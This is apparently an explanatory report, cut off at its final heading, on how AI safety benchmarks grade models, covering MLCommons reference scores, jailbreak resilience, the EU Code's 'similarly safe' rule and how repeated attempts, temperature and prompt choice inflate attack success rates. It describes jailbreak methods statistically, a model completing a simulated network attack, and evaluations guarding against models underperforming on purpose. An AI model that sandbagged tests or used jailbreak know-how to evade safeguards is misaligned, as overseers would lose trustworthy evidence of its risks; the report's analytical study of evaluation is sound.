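MLCommons doesn't name the two reference models in its results or its FAQ, or say when it last recalculated their scores. Under the rule, one of the two models should be Gemma 2 9b, a Google model with about 9 billion parameters, because it is the only system on the list that got Very Good and is small enough to qualify. (Phi 3.5 MoE is also open but has more than 15 billion parameters.) The other model sets the reference score, so it must have a grade of Good. It is most likely Llama 3.1 8b or Phi 3.5 Mini.

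If that inference is right, choosing the higher rate made a large difference. Gemma's grade means it had at most half as many violations as the reference, so using Gemma's rate as the reference score would at least double every ratio. The other reference model would drop to Fair or Poor, as would every Good system with a current ratio of 0.75 or more.

The English reference probably dates from the original launch. In June 2026 MLCommons still described the safety benchmark as version 1.0, with the same grading scale. The FAQ had called it version 1.1 in May 2025, when the benchmark covered English and French, but with the same grading rule.

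MLCommons publishes separate results for each language. In January 2026 the French edition of its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* graded Gemma 2 9b and Phi 3.5 Mini as Good, and Mistral Large with an output filter as Very Good. Gemma's grade was lower than in English, and Mistral's was higher. Readers can't tell from the grades alone whether either system behaves differently in French, because the reference score may also differ. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* allow comparisons only between official results from the same benchmark, version and language. A company that advertises its grade must state the version, the language and the date it looked up the result, but it doesn't have to state its violation rate or the reference score.

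The French page also lists three systems, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, whose providers prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to leave out their results. On a relative scale, a withdrawal can affect other systems' grades. If the developer of one of the two reference models withdrew it, the third-best accessible system would replace it, and the reference score would stay the same or rise.

### Two baselines in the jailbreak benchmark

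In October 2025, MLCommons published a draft benchmark, version 0.5, for resistance to jailbreaks. In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) tested 39 unnamed open-weight text systems. They gave each system 1,200 AILuminate prompts as written, then the same prompts altered with a range of known jailbreak techniques. A new judge assessed both sets of responses.

The benchmark uses each system's result on the unaltered prompts as a baseline for its result under attack. The difference is the Resilience Gap. Across the 39 systems, the average share of safe responses fell from 79.9% to 60.1% under attack, a gap of 19.8 percentage points.

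A system can have a small gap and still be unsafe. Sexual content had the smallest average gap of the twelve hazards, at 6.4 points, but it also had the lowest share of safe responses under attack, at 52.9%. The gap was small because only 59.3% of the systems' responses were safe even without an attack.

Goel and colleagues kept the five grade bands but replaced the composite reference with a single unnamed system. They chose it from open-weight systems that performed well in general use and were small enough to run easily. They didn't require it to be among the safest of these, so the guarantee about the two best accessible systems no longer applies in the same form.

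MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* lists the boundaries between grades as violation rates of 0.1%, 7.7%, 23.1% and 46.3%. Since the Good grade ends at 1.5 times the reference score, that score must be about 23.1 ÷ 1.5 = 15.4%. A system could therefore give a violating response to more than one prompt in five and still be graded Good, though some of those violations may be responses that the judge wrongly flagged.

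The same boundaries apply to both sets of prompts. On the unaltered prompts, the average violation rate of 20.1% is 1.3 times the reference score, a grade of Good. Under attack, the average of 39.9% is 2.6 times the reference score, a grade of Fair. Of the 39 individual systems, 29 also dropped by one grade under attack, six dropped by two and four kept the same grade. Three systems got Very Good on the unaltered prompts, but none did better than Good under attack.

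MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* planned a full version 1.0 of the jailbreak benchmark for the first quarter of 2026, but in June 2026 MLCommons still listed it as a version 0.5 draft. The wider programme had grown by then, and MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reported 109 models tested across the family of benchmarks.

### The case for grading by ratio

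A relative grade sets a standard that developers can meet. When two small models that anyone can download have earned Good, a developer whose model gets Fair can't claim that the technology to do better doesn't exist, and a buyer has safer alternatives. With a fixed limit, MLCommons would have to choose a number without knowing what is achievable, and might set one that every system passes or every system fails.

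MLCommons also avoids having to translate a violation rate into harm. Ghosh and colleagues argue that the judge's errors also affect the reference score, so they distort the ratio less than the violation rate.

Ghosh and colleagues also expect the reference system to do better as technology improves, which would make each relative grade harder to earn. If the prompts and judge stay the same, testing another accessible system can lower the overall reference score but can't raise it. The reference score for an individual hazard can rise, however. A new model could enter the top two because it has fewer violations overall, yet have more on privacy than the model it replaced, which would make a good privacy grade easier to earn.

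The reference score also improves only after small open models become safer and MLCommons tests the new ones and recalculates it. Even large safety gains in the biggest companies' flagship systems would not change the score.

### The case against

The main objection is that a relative grade does not reflect any judgement about how much harm is acceptable. If every accessible system is unsafe, a system can earn Good by being about as unsafe as the best of them. The limit of 23.1% in the jailbreak benchmark shows that this can happen, and limits for single hazards can be looser. In one system's detailed report, MLCommons put the upper limit for Good on violent crimes at 37.1%, which implies a reference score of about 24.7%. If a reference score rose above 33.3%, no system could get Poor, because even a system that violated the standard every time would have a ratio below 3.

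MLCommons accepts part of this objection. Beside the English results, it cautions that a good grade indicates risk as low as or lower than that of accessible models, and doesn't mean that a system is risk free. In its FAQ, it advises readers not to rely on AILuminate alone. Goel and colleagues also say that their jailbreak grades are not an assessment of risk. They point out that an attacker needs to succeed only once, so any violation rate above zero could arguably carry nearly the same risk.

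The limit for Excellent is fixed, so it gives developers a goal that doesn't loosen when other systems are unsafe. But it protects users only if buyers or regulators insist on Excellent, and none of the listed systems has earned that grade. All the lower grades depend on the reference system.

In its FAQ, MLCommons describes Good as a "competitive" level of safety given the state of the art, which is a fair description of a ratio near 1. It also calls Good the "minimum acceptable level of safety", but the calculation doesn't support that because it only compares systems with one another.

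The difference matters most to the non-technical users for whom Ghosh and colleagues designed the overall grade. These users are deciding whether to release, buy or permit a system, and they may well read Good as a judgement that the system is safe enough. Publishing the violation rate and the reference score next to each grade would make that mistake less likely. For now, a reader can work out the reference score by doubling the upper limit for Very Good in a system's detailed report.

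## Rules that a new model be no worse than an earlier one

MLCommons compares systems from many companies with one shared reference. A simpler rule passes a new model if it is no worse than an earlier one, often from the same developer. This rule is attractive because the decision to release the earlier model seems to have settled how much risk is acceptable, so nobody has to work that out again. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes a version of the rule.

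### The argument and its premises

The usual argument is short: the earlier model was acceptable, the new one scores no worse, so the new one is acceptable too. As it stands, the conclusion doesn't follow. Equal scores mean equal risk only if the test picks up whatever makes a model dangerous and people use both models in the same conditions. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The earlier model's risk was acceptable, and it still is.
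2. The new model scores no worse than the earlier one.
3. The tests would reveal any way in which the new model is more dangerous.
4. People will use the new model in the same conditions as the earlier one.

A smaller, cheaper version of an assessed model, sold to the same customers with the same tools, may well satisfy all four conditions. A full new assessment would then be expensive and probably find little. The argument is weaker for other releases.

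A model's presence on the market doesn't show that anyone found its risk acceptable. Its developer may have released it before a good test for the danger existed, or people may have found new ways to misuse it since. Suppose a reference model gave harmful answers to 2% of prompts at launch, and researchers later showed that slightly rewording the prompts raised the rate to 30%. A new model that also scores 2% on the original prompts may have the same weakness.

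Developers can also be unsure whether their existing models meet their own standards. Anterola and colleagues quote the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, where Anthropic admits that "many models already" provide significant help if its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons is read literally. Anthropic thinks this reading misses the risks its policy is about, and has signalled that it will probably revise the wording. Until it does, a critic could disagree with Anthropic about whether Opus 4.7 was acceptable, and so about any model that passed because it was no worse than Opus 4.7.

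A new model can also have an overall score no worse than its predecessor's and still do worse in one category. A stricter rule would require the new model to match its predecessor in every category, but an equally safe model could then score worse in one of them by chance.

The premise about what the tests reveal fails most clearly when a model gains an ability that the old test never covered. Anterola and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6 completed it in none. A test that counts harmful answers to single prompts doesn't measure this ability, so the two models could score the same on such a test.

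The conditions of use can change even when the model's answers don't. To estimate the harm from misuse, Anterola and colleagues multiply three quantities:

expected harm = N × P × h

Here N is the number of attempts at misuse per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. With invented figures of 1,000 attempts, a 2% chance of success and €50,000 of harm per success, the expected harm is €1 million a year. If the model's user base triples and attempts triple with it, the expected harm rises to €3 million. The model's test score doesn't change, because it can be evidence about P but not about N.

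A new tool can raise P and h as well. If the developer connects the same model to an email account, a harmful response that would otherwise have only appeared on a screen can be sent to thousands of people. The effect of such changes is hard to predict from tests of the model alone.

The method of release matters too. Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a model available through a public API. The factor is below 1 when the developer restricts access, and can be above 1 for open weights, because people can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. The exact values are the researchers' assumptions, but it makes sense for the factor to rise as access widens. A developer that published a new model's weights couldn't rely on the record of an earlier model that it had kept behind an API.

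A model's risk can change even when a provider gives only a few users access on different terms from the public. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* cites trusted access programmes, which do this for selected users. According to GovAI, providers' evaluations have focused on standard release and covered these programmes less consistently. A biological risk score for the standard version may be a poor guide to the risk of the version that selected users get.

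### The rule in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks specific to such models. Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show compliance. The European Commission's official page for it, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, gives the code's publication date as 10 July 2025 and lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the no-worse-than rule.

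The rule is in Appendix 2 of that chapter, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted as independent experts for the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. It applies to each systemic risk separately. Every signatory must consider at least four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A new model could therefore qualify as no worse on manipulation and still have to meet the full requirements for cyberattacks.

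#### Which models can serve as a reference

A model can be a "safe reference model" for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter's publication. Alternatively, it has completed the chapter's full risk assessment with the finding that its risks are acceptable, and the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these rules, has received the provider's report on it.
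- The provider has sufficient knowledge of its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its systemic risks are unacceptable.

The chapter presumes that a provider knows enough about its own models. It presumes the same about another company's model only if the provider has everything it would need to carry out the full assessment itself, including the model's parameters. Published test results alone don't create that presumption.

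The option for models already on the market is the weak point. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who led the drafting named OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus among the most advanced models on the EU market. Both meet the date condition without having gone through the Code's assessment. Yet Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic had provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as past its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons. That model could be a safe reference for biological risk only if its safeguards were good enough, and the provider would be the first to judge whether they were.

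The chapter allows older models as references because no model had completed its assessment when the chapter appeared, and there would otherwise have been no references. But it sets no date after which an older model ceases to qualify. An old reference is usually less capable, which makes the test stricter because the new model must score no higher. However, the older model's safeguards may be out of date, so matching them would prove little.

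#### The test for the new model

The provider can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" if three further conditions hold:

- After looking for risks, the provider doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
- The new model's scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks, which must be at least state of the art, are all lower than or equal to the reference model's scores, within a negligible margin of error.
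- No known difference between the models could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

This rule counts lower scores as safer, so it suits tests of dangerous capability, such as virology questions or simulated cyberattacks. The provider's benchmarks have to meet the standards for the chapter's main evaluations, including good methods for drawing out the model's abilities and reducing the chance that it underperforms on purpose.

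No score may be higher than the earlier model's, so a new flagship that is clearly more capable than its predecessor can't qualify. Smaller or older models are the most likely to benefit. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos calls the rule "a pretty broad ranging clause" and cites it as one reason the Code concentrates on the frontier.

The conditions cover most of the hard cases. A risk that the old test never covered should come up when the provider looks for new ways to cause harm. A new tool counts as a difference between the models, since the drafters list access to tools as a source of risk. They also list a wider user base, but that isn't a characteristic of the model, so the provider would have to catch it under "other reasonable grounds", which relies more on the provider's judgement than on any test.

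#### Margins without numbers

When comparing scores, the provider can ignore differences within the negligible margin of error and minor increases in capability that don't materially increase risk. But it has to include a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and for what it doesn't know about the reference model.

None of these allowances has a numerical value, so two providers could reach opposite conclusions from the same scores and both claim to be following the Code. Suppose a reference model scores 40% on a virology test, the new model scores 41%, and repeated runs of either vary by about two points. One provider could call the difference negligible and pass the new model. Another, which allowed a safety margin of three points, would require a score of 37% or less and fail it.

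Project DISCO, an industry blog, complained that the chapter's third draft lacked clarity, citing the new terms "safe-originator model" and "safely derived model", which appear to be earlier versions of the final terms. The final chapter sets out conditions for each status, but providers still choose the tolerance, which determines the outcome in close cases.

#### The duties that fall away

A provider that relies on the rule can skip or reduce four duties.

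| Duty | What the provider no longer has to do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | Have qualified independent evaluators test the model | Only for the risk on which the model qualifies |
| Outside testing after release | Give independent evaluators free access to the model, to its visible reasoning and to the version with the fewest safeguards | Only for the risk on which the model qualifies |
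| Regular updates | Send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, a duty that covers a provider's most capable models | The model must qualify on every systemic risk that the provider has identified |
| Publication | Publish a summary of the report on the model | The provider can also leave its general safety framework unpublished only if all its models qualify |

The provider still has to identify and analyse the risks, run its own evaluations, monitor the model after release and report serious incidents. Its report to the AI Office must explain how both the reference model and the new model meet their conditions. The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks.

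The rule lets a provider skip independent evaluation when it has judged its own model to be no worse than an earlier one. The provider chooses the reference model and the benchmarks, runs the tests and decides what counts as a negligible difference. The AI Office may then be the only outside reader of the provider's argument. Skipping independent evaluation is reasonable for a small model that is far below its reference on every test. But the provider can also skip it for a model that only just passes, where it would be most useful.

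#### When the reference loses its status

A reference model can lose its status, for example if an incident gives reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable. The provider then has six months to find another safe reference model or carry out every duty it skipped for the newer model. Six months is long enough for several releases, since OpenAI published system cards for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 within about five months.

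The provider has six months to replace the comparison, but it may have to deal with a known danger sooner. The chapter's definition of a "similar model" includes both safe reference models and the models that passed by comparison with them. A serious incident involving a similar model is one of the listed reasons for updating a risk report, and the provider should make the update within a reasonable time. If it then finds that the newer model's risks are no longer acceptable, it has to act, by restricting or withdrawing the model if necessary.

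#### Can a model that passed by similarity become a reference?

Samwald and colleagues don't say directly whether a model released as similarly safe to an earlier one can itself serve as a reference. Suppose a provider puts Model A through the full assessment, releases Model B as similarly safe to A, and now wants to compare Model C with B. Samwald and colleagues require any reference model released since the chapter's publication to have completed the full assessment. In the six-month rule, they describe models such as B as having been exempt from parts of that assessment. Together, these passages mean that B hasn't completed it, so the provider has to compare C with A.

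The stricter reading, that B has not completed the full assessment, is the better one, although one more sentence in the appendix would have removed the doubt. A provider could argue that B must have completed the assessment in some sense, because the chapter requires it before any model goes on the market and states no exception for similar models. But the six-month rule requires the provider to complete the exempted parts when A loses its status, and there would be nothing left to complete if B had already completed the full assessment. The stricter reading also fits the drafters' request that signatories interpret the chapter in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk.

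The stricter reading prevents small tolerances from adding up over a series of models, each allowed to be slightly worse than the one before. B can still become a reference, on the same terms as any other model, once the provider completes the missing parts, mainly the outside evaluations.

Models from before July 2025 are the exception, since they need no assessment under the Code. A provider could compare a series of new models directly with one of these. The tolerances wouldn't accumulate, because the reference would stay the same, but every comparison would rely on a model that had never been assessed under the Code.

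#### Use and enforcement in 2026

Providers have had time to prepare for the rule. In August 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an example safety framework that developers could adapt, with a section on similarly safe or safer models (METR, 2025). *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI described in July 2026 how its safety work follows the Code.

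There appears to be no public example of a provider relying on Appendix 2 in 2026, but this is weak evidence that none has. Providers send their justification to the AI Office, and the rule removes their duty to publish a summary, so a provider could rely on it without the public finding out.

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that the Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures through the AI Office. Martino Lena objects that the office has to enforce against definitions it has little power over and can't easily compare. She wants a public classification of the choices behind safety claims, including what a provider takes "safe" to mean and when it stops testing. Appendix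 2 would be a good candidate for this classification, because a provider that disclosed its reference model, benchmarks and margins would open most of its argument to scrutiny.

GovAI describes a similar difficulty with biological risk, where providers' evaluations are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

### Judging a model by the size of its jump

A rule that a new model be no worse than an earlier one is of little use when everyone expects the new model to be more capable. Anterola and colleagues base their threshold for systems that automate AI research on the trend in AI progress, so it allows for gains in capability. They don't try to estimate the harm from these systems, because the systems could worsen many risks, from concentration of power to loss of control.

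The evaluator first measures progress with a capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The evaluator then estimates the past trend in that number and checks whether the new model's gain over the previous frontier model breaks the trend. Anterola and colleagues say that this threshold covers the language that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI already use for automated AI research.

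The test case is Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 161 on the index, compared with 145 for Claude Opus 4.5. The 16-point gain can't be interpreted without knowing how fast the index normally rises. The two models came out less than five months apart. At a normal rate of one point a month, the gain would be more than three times what the trend predicts. At three points a month, it would be roughly on trend.

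The choice of reference model also matters here. Claude Opus 4.6 came out between Opus 4.5 and the newer model, so comparing those two covers more than one release. If a rule limited the gain per release, a developer could stay under the limit by releasing more often. Limiting the gain per month instead would avoid this.

Anthropic warns that its index scores are not comparable with public ones, so an outsider can't compare the 161 with a rival's score on a public index. The comparison between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.5 can still be sound if Anthropic calculated both scores the same way. But the proposal is meant to give companies a common minimum that third parties can check. To check it, an auditor would need either a public index or access to the developer's data.

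The proposal also differs from the EU rule in Appendix 2, which requires a new model to be no more capable than its reference. The trend rule allows a new model to be much more capable, provided that progress isn't faster than before. If scores had been rising by 15 points a year, new models could keep gaining 15 points a year without breaking the rule, however dangerous they became. The rule is therefore better suited to detecting a sudden acceleration than to deciding whether a model is safe to release.

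### Fixed limits and rivals' releases

A fixed limit does not require choosing a reference model. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues propose that a developer should strengthen its safeguards if a model completes the 32-step simulated attack even once with a budget of 100 million tokens (small units of text). GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six, so both would have reached the limit.

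OpenAI and Anthropic responded differently. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 in its High category for cyber capability and introduced extra safeguards. Anthropic's safety policy had no cyber threshold, because the company had dropped the category in February 2026 after earlier deferring a decision on where to set one. A comparison with Opus 4.6, which never completed the attack, would have flagged Mythos Preview too. A further advantage of the fixed limit is that it applies the same standard to both companies.

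Whether a model passes still depends on how the test is run. A model with a 5% chance of completing the attack on each attempt would have about a 40% chance of completing it at least once in ten attempts, and a 64% chance in twenty. A developer that stopped after ten attempts would be more likely to pass the model than one that made twenty.

Developers can also fix the baseline instead of the pass mark. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical risk is based on how much a model would help a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold uses a baseline without generative AI. Neither baseline changes when another company releases a more dangerous model. But both become harder to use over time, because evaluators have to work out what a novice could have done with tools that few people now use on their own.

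When a company publishes a powerful model's parameters, it can also end another company's duty under the EU Code to secure a weaker model. Signatories normally have to protect a model's parameters from theft, but a model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download.

This makes sense for theft, since a thief would gain little by stealing a model that is worse than a free one. But "less capable" is a general description. A model could be weaker than the free one at most tasks and still be better at finding flaws in software, which would make it worth stealing.

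Developers apply similar reasoning to their safeguards. OpenAI's safety framework accounts for other companies' behaviour by considering marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to what already exists. If a rival has released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, people who want to cause harm can use that one, so strict safeguards on OpenAI's model may prevent little harm while inconveniencing legitimate users. This reasoning is valid within limits.

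A marginal-risk argument does not assume that the earlier model was acceptable. Under Appendix 2, a provider can't use a reference model if there are reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable. In a marginal-risk argument, the rival's model can be unacceptable, and the argument is stronger when it is. Each release also adds to the existing risk against which the next is compared. If five developers in turn each added 10% to the existing risk, and each considered that small, the total would rise by 61%. Anterola and colleagues warn of the same upward pressure on risk when thresholds differ, because a company with strict conditions has a reason to match a competitor with weaker ones.

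The AI Office discussed marginal-risk clauses at a meeting with signatories on 17 July 2026, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. In its report on the meeting, published on 3 August, the Office accepted such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict requirements for evidence and procedure. A signatory that wanted to relax its safeguards because of a rival's release would therefore need much more than the rival's published score.

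## When prompts, attempts and sampling settings differ

Part of the difference between two models' scores may come from how the models were tested. The testers may have used different prompts, numbers of attempts per prompt, temperature settings or software around the model. Comparing the scores with a ratio, a tolerance or the EU's similarity rule treats the whole difference as a difference between the models.

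### What each score estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues define what an attack success rate estimates by specifying a success criterion (which responses count as harmful), a distribution of goals (which harmful requests matter, and how often each comes up) and the conditions of the attempt (what the attacker knows and can change). They add an aggregation rule, which turns the results of several attempts at one goal into a single success or failure. The rate estimates the probability of success, under those conditions and by that rule, for a goal drawn at random from that distribution. A real test uses a judge in place of the criterion and a list of prompts in place of the distribution.

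Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a sound comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two target quantities are worth comparing as evidence for the claim someone wants to make. The second, measurement validity, is that each score accurately measures its own target quantity.

A larger sample doesn't help meet either condition, because it narrows the margin of error around whatever the test estimates, even if that is the wrong thing. The conditions also don't require identical tests. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of toxic speech in Canada, where a tester needs one definition of toxicity but separate prompts in English and French. Identical tests can also mislead, for instance when the judge makes more mistakes on one model's responses than on the other's.

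### One attempt or many

An attack success rate is a share of goals, not of attempts, so testers can raise it just by trying each goal more often. If every attempt on a prompt has the same probability p of success, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If a prompt draws a harmful response with probability p = 0.01 on each attempt, the probability of at least one harmful response in K = 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99^392 = 0.98, so the prompt will almost certainly count as a success.

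The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues critique. Huang and colleagues tested two attack methods on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat and concluded that method A, with a success rate of 0.89, was more effective than method B, with 0.31. For method A, they drew eight responses to each prompt under each of 49 combinations of sampling settings, or 392 per prompt. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the prompt counted as a success if the judge also rated that response a success. For method B, they drew one response per prompt.

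The two numbers can't support that conclusion. If all 392 attempts on a prompt had the same chance of success, a rate of 0.89 would fit an average single-attempt rate anywhere from about 0.6%, if every prompt had the same small chance, to 89%, if 89% of prompts always succeeded and the rest never did. Method B's 31% is well within that range. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving method B 392 attempts as well. This would have been possible because method B generated 500 candidate prompts for each goal, and Huang and colleagues tested only the last.

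The same uncertainty affects an ordinary safety baseline. The invented model from earlier had 24 violations in 1,200 single attempts, or 2%. The rate after ten attempts per prompt would still be 2% if the same 24 prompts fail every time, but 18% if every prompt has a 2% chance of failing on each attempt. The published score is the same in both cases, so if a later tester allows ten attempts per prompt and gets 12% for a new model, nobody can tell from that score which model is safer.

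Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment to find out whether method A's sampling settings or its extra attempts had made the model less safe. They used the same 100 prompts, drew 49 responses for each prompt under each of the 49 combinations, and added runs at higher temperatures. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the single-attempt success rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures. The best-of-49 rate, which counts a prompt as a success if any of its 49 responses succeeds, rose with temperature.

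The two rates diverge because a higher temperature spreads the risk over more prompts. The chance of success fell for many prompts, but for many others it rose from practically zero to slightly above zero. These changes roughly cancel in the average. With 49 attempts, though, even a prompt with a 5% chance per attempt succeeds at least once 92% of the time. On the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, the single-attempt rate also rose noticeably with temperature, so it does not stay flat for every model.

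A mismatch in attempts can also exaggerate the advantage of every method in a study. Chu and colleagues compared 17 attack methods, each with about 50 attempts per prompt, against a baseline of the unaltered prompts sent once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline's success rate was 0.31 and the best method's was 0.88. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the unaltered prompts 50 times at a temperature of 2.0, the success rate was 0.83. They used a different judge, so the remaining gap of 0.05 means little. But most of the best method's apparent advantage could have come from repetition, and most of the other methods scored below 0.6, lower than the unaltered prompts sent 50 times.

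Chouldechova and colleagues found that published work uses the name "Top-1" for two different counting rules. One counts a prompt as a success if any attack works on it, and the other reports the success rate of the best single attack. If ten attacks each work on a different tenth of the prompts, the first rule gives 100% and the second gives 10%.

### Prompts that don't measure harm

Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts, ten for each of 16 categories that large AI companies' usage policies restrict. Before any attack, the models they tested complied with between 31% and 52% of the prompts, and with 80% or more in some categories. Either the models were very unsafe or the prompts weren't very harmful.

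Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found many of them harmless. One in the adult-content category asks for tips on using adult dating apps, which the policies don't forbid on any sensible reading. They also checked the ten political prompts against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying would clearly break the policy for one prompt and clearly not for two. The other seven were borderline, often because the prompt asked whether the model *could* do something, such as write campaign material, without giving it enough detail to do so. Llama 3 asked for more information in response to three of the ten prompts.

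Yet Chu and colleagues reported that political prompts had the highest success rate of any category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at over 80%, and contrasted this with OpenAI's explicit ban. Another reader might classify some of the seven borderline prompts differently, but only a very strict reading would support the claim.

Invalid prompts can make an unsafe model score the same as a safe one. For example, suppose two prompts in a set of ten are harmless. The reference model answers those two and refuses the other eight. A new model refuses the two harmless prompts and complies with two of the harmful ones. Both models score 20% because each answered two of the ten prompts. The new model therefore passes any rule requiring it to score no worse than the reference model, although it gave two harmful answers and the reference model gave none.

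Testers rarely check that the prompts in one category are as hard to resist as those in another, so a model may have a higher violation rate for hate than for crime only because the hate prompts were harder to resist. Chouldechova and colleagues allow such a comparison when the prompts in each category follow the pattern of real use. The rates then measure how often each kind of violation occurs among the harmful requests that people actually send.

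### Refusals that change from run to run

Most safety tests take one response per prompt. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often a second response would have led to a different verdict. He sent 876 harmful requests, without any attack or system prompt, to four small open-weight models, running each request five times with different random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each response, 20 per request from each model, as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

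Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label. When only responses at the same temperature were compared, the average share rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at 1.0. At temperature 0 a model always picks the most likely next token and should give the same response every time, but small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the response. Some of the label changes came from the judge, which gave mixed labels to 9 of the 154 requests for which Qwen 2.5's five responses were identical.

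These shares overstate how much a simple pass-or-fail score would vary. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average share of requests with changing labels fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in the overall rate. Full compliance was lowest, at 3.0%, at temperature 1.0, where labels changed most. Larsen suspects that the models' output had become too incoherent to be much help. So a tester can't assume that a baseline measured at a low temperature would be worse at a high one, or predict how much it would change.

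Single-attempt verdicts on individual prompts are less reliable. For Llama 3.1 8B, one response agreed with the majority of five responses 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. The true agreement is probably a little lower, because the single response was one of the five. Larsen recommends one sample per prompt at temperature 0 and more as the temperature rises.

The topic made a large difference too. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. By that measure, 89% of the copyright requests were unstable, but none of the self-harm requests were, though there were only 15 of them. A baseline for copyright therefore needs more repeated runs than one for self-harm. All four models had between 7 and 12 billion parameters, and Larsen leaves open whether responses from much larger models vary as much.

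### Wording, system prompts and reasoning effort

Small changes in wording sometimes hardly matter. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), researchers trained models from four families to refuse in different ways, then added "Let's think step by step" to the start of each test prompt. The changes in compliance were small and went in both directions. The training method still mattered far more than the added sentence.

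The format of the question can matter much more. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave models the same questions with and without multiple-choice options. Without the options, the models scored 19.6 percentage points better on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and 4.8 points better on a test of social bias, but 9.2 points worse on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Gringras used a language model to judge the open-ended answers and extracted the chosen option from the multiple-choice ones, so the gaps include any difference between the two scoring methods. Even so, the gaps are a problem for anyone who compares a multiple-choice baseline with an open-ended score.

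There is less evidence on system prompts. Gringras cites earlier work in which the system prompt shaped an agent's behaviour as much as the underlying model did. Written instructions can also affect one model more than another. In the GPT-6 Astra card, the confirmation policy affected GPT-5.6 Sol far more than Astra, so a tester who knew only Sol's two rates would have badly overestimated the policy's effect on Astra.

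Studies seem to disagree about how reasoning effort affects safety. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, with reasoning switched on and off. Refusal rates changed by at most 1.5 points, or three prompts. But Gringras cites a study by Jiang and colleagues in which longer chains of reasoning made 13 models less safe.

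A larger experiment helps explain how both could be right. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested four open-weight models on 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones. They generated 32 responses to each prompt with reasoning and 32 without, and took the majority verdict from each set. Between 70% and 97% of prompts kept the same verdict, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Where verdicts changed, no model improved on both types. With reasoning, three models tended to comply more with both types, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both.

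Ri and colleagues also found a reason why reasoning often changes so little. They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning. The classifier predicted with 76% to 88% accuracy whether the model would ultimately refuse, compared with 50% for guessing.

The choice of prompts probably explains part of the difference between the studies. Ri and colleagues used harder prompts because their models did almost perfectly on the standard ones. Li and colleagues measured the net change in refusals, in which changes in opposite directions cancel. A mismatch in reasoning effort may therefore matter little when a tester compares refusal rates on ordinary harmful requests, but it could determine the result on borderline prompts.

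Reasoning effort can affect scores on dangerous-capability tests even when no model refuses a task. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI changed GPT-5.6 Sol's published score on ExploitBench, a cyber benchmark, from 5.5% to 11.5%. The higher score came from a level of reasoning that OpenAI doesn't sell for Sol, and the company said it was looking into changing the figure back. A new model that scored 9% would rank above Sol on the old figure but below it on the new one.

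### The harness

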